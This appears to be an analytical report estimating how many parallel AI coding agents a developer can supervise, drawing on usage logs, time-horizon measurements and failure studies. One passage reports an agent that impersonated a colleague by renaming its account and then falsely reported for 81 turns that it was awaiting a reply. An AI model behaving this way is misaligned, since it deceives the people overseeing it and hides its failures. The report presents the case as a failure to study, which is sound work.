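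Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) gives a higher figure, reporting that more than 60 per cent of Codex users run several tasks at once at some point during the day. OpenAI supplied both sets of numbers, but they probably count users or tasks differently, since otherwise the weekly figure should be higher than the daily one.

The peak number of agents a person runs is also a poor guide to ordinary work. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, an analysis of 30 days of Claude Code records by a company that sells such analytics, found that 84 per cent of users peaked at one or two agents and 4.7 per cent reached four or more. Even people with higher peaks spent more than 80 per cent of their active time with a single agent. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), an April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, found that 69 per cent said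 they used a single agent and 63 per cent said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used 5,305 Claude Code sessions from January 2026 to calculate how many agents seven of its technical staff ran at once (*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents*, 2026). When at least one agent was active, six of the staff averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 agents. The seventh averaged 2.32, despite often having more than ten windows open. This person wrote detailed plans in advance so that some agents could run alone for one to three hours or more.

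The same person also had the largest estimated time saving. Their Claude Code tasks would have taken an estimated 11.6 times as long without AI, compared with 2.1 to 6.3 times for the other six people. METR treats these figures as upper limits, because people give agents some tasks that they wouldn't otherwise bother to do. A sample of seven people is also too small to separate the effect of parallel agents from differences in skill and type of work.

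The number of agents one person runs may be rising. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports, from figures OpenAI published in September, that OpenAI's typical researcher ran four agents in parallel and that agents logged 3.14 eight-hour days of work for each eight-hour day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) notes that these figures measure how much work the researchers handed over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The figures also don't show how much of the work anyone checked.

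### A test with and without a dashboard

Controlled evidence is scarce. METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools had developers work on one task at a time, so it couldn't measure any gain from parallel agents. Long and colleagues did test people with several agents. Their 16 participants, most fairly new to parallel agents, each had two 20-minute sessions with six small programming tasks. In one session they used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. In the other they also had ParallelPilot, which pointed out tasks that would conflict, logged each agent's work and showed which agents needed attention.

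| Average per person | Ordinary tools | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (own rating, 1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (own rating, 1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

All the differences except the one in control were statistically significant. People therefore got more work out of the same agents with a better display, as expected from the robot experiments. But the study didn't test for the number of agents at which output stops rising, because people chose how many to run. At most four tasks could sensibly run at once, since two changed the same file and another two had to be done in sequence.

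More importantly for the review ceiling, Long and colleagues left code review and merging out of the sessions. Participants had to start agents, answer questions and notice when the work was finished, but the sessions excluded most of the work whose time b represents. The study shows that developers can keep track of more agents with help, but it doesn't show that they can check more work. Participants' trust in the code and their success in redirecting agents didn't improve significantly, and one participant said the tool made them less likely to inspect the work deeply.

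Long and colleagues also interviewed 14 more experienced users. Eight of them usually ran three agents, and the most anyone ran in an ordinary session was eight. One user described giving small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud, which is plausible if each result takes little time to check.

### Can software do the checking?

Superset argues that people spend most of their review time catching mistakes that software could have caught first. It proposes several reviewing agents, each looking for a different kind of problem, and tests in which an agent opens the finished program in a browser and tries it. The developer would see only work that had passed, with a short summary and a preview.

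Osmani thinks human attention is the limit, but also wants agents to use tests to prove that the routine 80 per cent of their work is correct. If that cut review from 10 minutes per hour to 2, b would fall to 1/30 and the ceiling would rise from 7 agents to 31. With no human review, the ceiling would disappear, and fan-out would depend on how long each task takes to set up, as in the last column of the earlier table.

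Some teams already work this way. Willison describes a group at the software company StrongDM in which nobody looks at the code the agents write. He also describes an experiment in which Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, ran hundreds of agents on one project. Planning agents divided up the work, other agents carried it out, and a judging agent decided after each cycle whether the project was complete. In about a week, the agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. The first release had no build instructions and was failing its automated checks. After Cursor fixed these problems, Willison got the browser to display web pages with only small visible faults.

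Directing agents through other agents also changes what fan-out counts. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) tests three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, that can each start further agents for parts of a task. A developer may then have dozens running but deal with only one, much as the OFFSET commander gave a single order to many vehicles. The number of conversations a developer can handle no longer limits the number of agents, but a failure inside the group is easier to miss.

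Automated checking has limits too. A test covers only what someone thought to test, and a reviewing agent can misread the instructions in the same way as the agent it reviews. Someone also has to decide what to build, and Superset admits that planning becomes a bottleneck with 100 agents because nobody can write 100 good specifications a day. Software that removes most of b can therefore leave a as the limit.

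The two sides disagree mainly about how small b can become, and the answer probably depends on the task. A web browser suits automated checking because detailed standards and test suites already define its correct behaviour. The tasks that Willison runs in parallel are also easy to check, such as trial programs he intends to discard and small repairs that a test can confirm. Tests help much less with a strange bug or the design of a new system, where Osmani says the work consists of judgement. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), he suggests asking how much independence to allow for each task and what checks would justify it.

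The low numbers in the usage data could reflect a limit on attention, but they could also mean that most people hadn't found enough separate tasks to hand over. Experienced users still supervise their agents. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Anthropic found that these users let the agent work for longer instead of approving each step, but interrupted it more often during complex tasks. They had moved from management by consent towards management by exception, and still needed attention to decide when to step in.

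## How can neglect time and interaction time be estimated for language-model agents?

No published study appears to have measured both neglect time and interaction time for language-model agents and used them to predict fan-out. The robot experiments provide a method, and parts of it are easier with software because a computer can log everything the agent does and restart the same task from an identical copy.

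### A procedure

To make its own estimate, a team first needs one type of task, such as fixing reported bugs in one project, and a quality threshold, such as reviewers accepting at least 80 per cent of the results without changes. The agent must be able to meet that threshold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

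Next, the team needs a log with the time of every instruction, stop, question and review. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* divides such logs into turns, each bounded by human input. Suppose a developer gives an instruction at 10:00, the agent stops with a question at 10:25, and the developer opens the question at 10:31 and sends an answer at 10:37. The agent was active for 25 minutes, waited 6 minutes for the developer and then received 6 minutes of attention. A log that records only the instructions would show one interval of 37 minutes.

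The 25 minutes are activity time, which equals neglect time only if the work was still good when the agent stopped. To measure neglect time, the team can let the agent work alone for 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes on comparable tasks, much as Crandall and colleagues kept people from controlling their robots. A reviewer who doesn't know how long each run lasted then judges the work so far. Neglect time is the longest period after which the share of acceptable work still meets the threshold. If the agent stops early to ask a question, the run counts as a failure for every longer period, because the agent makes no progress while it waits. The tasks must be big enough that the agent doesn't finish before the period ends.

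Estimating the share of acceptable runs takes a large sample. If 40 out of 50 runs are acceptable, the estimate is 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. It takes several hundred runs to reliably distinguish a threshold of 95 per cent from 90.

Interaction time includes each visit, from reading the result to sending the next instruction, and any later repairs, even if someone else makes them. If each visit takes 8 minutes and one result in five needs another 10 minutes of repair, interaction time averages 10 minutes. Logs are less useful here because they don't record thinking. A window may be open while the developer is reading or at lunch, so the team needs screen recordings or an observer for at least some sessions. The team could instead calculate interaction time by dividing activity time by measured fan-out, but the fan-out equation would then hold automatically,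 as it nearly did in the robot races.

Finally, the same people should work with one, two, four and six agents, in random order, while the team counts accepted results per hour. Neglect time and interaction time may both change with the number of agents. People with more robots interrupted each one less, which lengthened measured neglect time. A developer with six agents has more to recall at every visit, which may lengthen interaction time. The main test of the estimates is whether times measured with two or four agents predict the number of agents at which accepted results per hour stop rising.

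### One agent, four thresholds

An invented example shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute it runs, and half of its runs are still sound after 120 minutes. Then

share of runs still sound after t minutes = 0.5^(t/120)

Neglect time is the point where this share falls to the chosen threshold, q:

NT = 120 × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

The table gives two versions of fan-out (NT/IT + 1). One keeps interaction time at 10 minutes, and the other uses 8 minutes per visit plus 10 minutes of repair for each run that went wrong.

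| Threshold | NT | Fan-out with IT of 10 minutes | IT including repairs | Fan-out including repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 min | 13.0 | 13.0 min | 10.2 |
| 80% | 39 min | 4.9 | 10.0 min | 4.9 |
| 95% | 9 min | 1.9 | 8.5 min | 2.0 |
| 99% | 2 min | 1.2 | 8.1 min | 1.2 |

The same agent's fan-out therefore depends on how many bad runs the developer can tolerate. It is about five if the required success rate is 80 per cent and about two if it is 95 per cent, because the stricter requirement cuts neglect time by more than three-quarters.

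Using the average time to the first error instead would be a mistake, because a developer who came back after that long would find the work spoiled 63 per cent of the time. For this agent, the average is 173 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 18.

A lower threshold can make better use of the developer's time. At 50 per cent, 13 minutes of the developer's time yield on average 60 minutes of sound agent work, compared with 31 minutes of work for 10 minutes of the developer's time at 80 per cent. The lower threshold is better as long as the developer catches every bad run and long runs take no longer to review than short ones. Neither condition is likely to hold for code, where longer runs usually take longer to review.

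### What METR's time horizon measures

METR publishes the best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can handle. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. METR also gives an 80 per cent horizon.

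This horizon resembles neglect time, since both concern how much an agent can do alone before its results become too poor. But the horizon is measured in human working time, and a supervisor needs to know how long the agent runs. If an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours and works 20 times as fast as a person, it reaches its 50 per cent point after 120 minutes, like the agent in the example. If the next model doubles the horizon and also works twice as fast, that point stays at 120 minutes. The developer can supervise no more agents than before, although each gets twice as much done between visits.

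A horizon also doesn't measure interaction time, and METR's agents get no human help during a task. In real use, an agent may stop long before its horizon to ask for a password.

The horizons have grown quickly. In early 2026, METR estimated 50 per cent horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

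Long horizons are hard to measure precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the other 26 would take them.

A horizon also depends on the kind of task. In the November update, models did worse at work that requires judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A week-long horizon on checkable tasks does not justify leaving an agent alone for even an hour on work like this.

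### Is the failure rate constant?

The example assumed that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), measuring time in the minutes a person would need to do the task. He found that it fitted METR's research-engineering tasks fairly well. This may be because a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole.

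If Ord is right that the failure rate is constant, the 80 per cent horizon should be about 32 per cent of the 50 per cent horizon. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. With a constant rate, the second figure would be 44 minutes. GPT-5 therefore failed more often on short tasks than would be expected from its results on long ones. If the agent in the example had the same ratio between its two horizons, its neglect time at 80 per cent would be 22 minutes instead of 39, and its fan-out would be 3.2 instead of 4.9.

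Errors in the task lengths could explain much of this gap. METR (2026) expects such errors to push 80 per cent horizons down and, for the most capable models, to push 50 per cent horizons up. It suggests that a correction might raise the 80 per cent horizons by about 20 per cent and lower the 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent. For GPT-5, this would give an 80 per cent horizon of 30 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 96 minutes. Given that 50 per cent horizon, a constant rate predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 31 minutes. The close match is partly luck, because METR made its estimates for the leading models of early 2026 and can't rule out corrections of zero or of twice that size.

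Mixing tasks can also make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. If some bugs are much harder than others of the same length, the agent fails on the hard ones early, and the runs that remain sound are mostly on easy ones. The share of sound runs then drops quickly at first and more slowly later, even if the failure rate is constant within each task. This is another reason to measure one type of task at a time.

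The timing of errors within runs provides separate evidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to find where the decisive error entered. In the 88 runs from their larger collection, the median decisive error came 18 per cent of the way through the run. If decisive errors occurred at a constant rate, the median for failed runs would be about 42 per cent for an agent that completes the task half the time, and 18 per cent only for one that succeeds about one time in fifty.

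This suggests that the risk is highest near the start, when the agent makes its plan, but the errors may appear earlier than they were for two reasons. First, an agent that goes wrong may then repeat itself for a long time, which lengthens the run and makes the error seem to come earlier. Second, a language model traced the errors. Its answer fell within one step of the one marked by human reviewers in 59 per cent of the 88 runs, and where they differed it usually chose an earlier step.

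Developers can reasonably assume a constant error rate as a first guess between two measured points, but it is a poor basis for calculating a 95 per cent threshold from a 50 per cent one. If errors do come early, briefly checking the plan could make the rest of the run much safer to neglect. Developers can test this by comparing runs with and without this check and adding the time it takes to interaction time.

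### Errors that show up late

Neglect time should end when the work goes wrong, but a log records only the agent's visible actions. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67 per cent of the run. In a failed one-hour run, the error would typically occur after about 11 minutes and stay hidden for another 40. Measuring neglect time up to the visible failure could therefore make it seem several times longer than it is.

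One example comes from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. To a developer glancing at a list of agents, the wait would have looked reasonable.

In 72 per cent of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those, no agent acted on it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. A person or a separate checking program that read this evidence might have caught the error, but Wang and colleagues judged this from the records and didn't rerun the tasks with such a check.

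The study also suggests that returning an agent to its state just before an error is often not enough to fix the problem. It would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated the error. Agents often responded to trouble by trying again or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the error. A developer has to find and correct the mistaken belief or instruction, and the time this takes should count as interaction time (IT).

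Some failures had causes outside the agents. The model provider's content filter stopped 26 of 58 runs of one system, Magentic-One, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A team measuring neglect time should record such crashes separately, because they still need a person's attention but are weak evidence of how well the agent works alone.

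The study left out successful runs, so its data can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The runs come from collections published in 2025 and mostly involve question-answering tasks. The agents never changed a system outside their test environment. Current agents may fail less often and in different places.

### What the companies' logs show

The largest body of data on how long agents run comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It measures the length of a turn, which is how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

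This is activity time, which is much better evidence of how people use the agent than of how long they could safely ignore it. Many turns are short because the request was small, like a robot's trip to a nearby target. Such a turn shows only that the agent could work alone for at least that long. Statisticians call such an observation censored and have standard methods for using it, but it would be wrong to treat 45 seconds as a neglect time. Fan-out also depends on average times, and a few very long turns can raise the average far above the median.

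The longest turns grew steadily and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that people give the agent less independence than it could handle. In the terms of Perkins and colleagues, this is the gap between how long an agent can work alone and how long people think it can. Turn length alone doesn't prove that this gap exists, because nobody scored the work at the end of each turn.

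Interruptions seem closer to the end of neglect time, since a person has decided to step in. New users interrupted about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users about 9 per cent. But the reasons vary:

| Why people interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
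| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change what they had asked for | 5% |

If these shares hold for new and experienced users alike, people interrupted only 2 to 3 per cent of turns to supply context or a correction. This figure doesn't measure how often the agent made mistakes, because people also miss mistakes or correct them after the turn. The higher rate among experienced users could mean they watch more closely or set harder tasks.

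The agent's reasons for stopping show what the developer has to do in each interaction. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), and in 12 per cent of cases it needed a password or other access. A developer can prevent access requests by granting access in advance, which lengthens neglect time without a better model. Choosing between approaches takes thought, and the study didn't record how long people spent on it. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. These averages don't show whether each intervention got shorter.

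OpenAI's figures relate human help to the size of the task. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on its own researchers, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents completed tasks with no help, which EconoTimes summarises in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

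| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March | Completed without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below what a time horizon of a working week would suggest, partly because researchers' real tasks are probably less tidy than METR's. The rates also fall when a researcher steps in early out of distrust or impatience, because the task then counts as needing help even if the agent would have finished it alone. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise since March can't be attributed to better models alone.

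Success without help also varied with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The report gives no running times, but a team could take them from its own logs. If both kinds of task take the agent 30 minutes and the failure rate is constant, neglect time at an 80 per cent threshold is 28 minutes for monitoring and 5 minutes for writing the code. With an interaction time of 10 minutes, one person could supervise three agents on monitoring but only one on writing the code.
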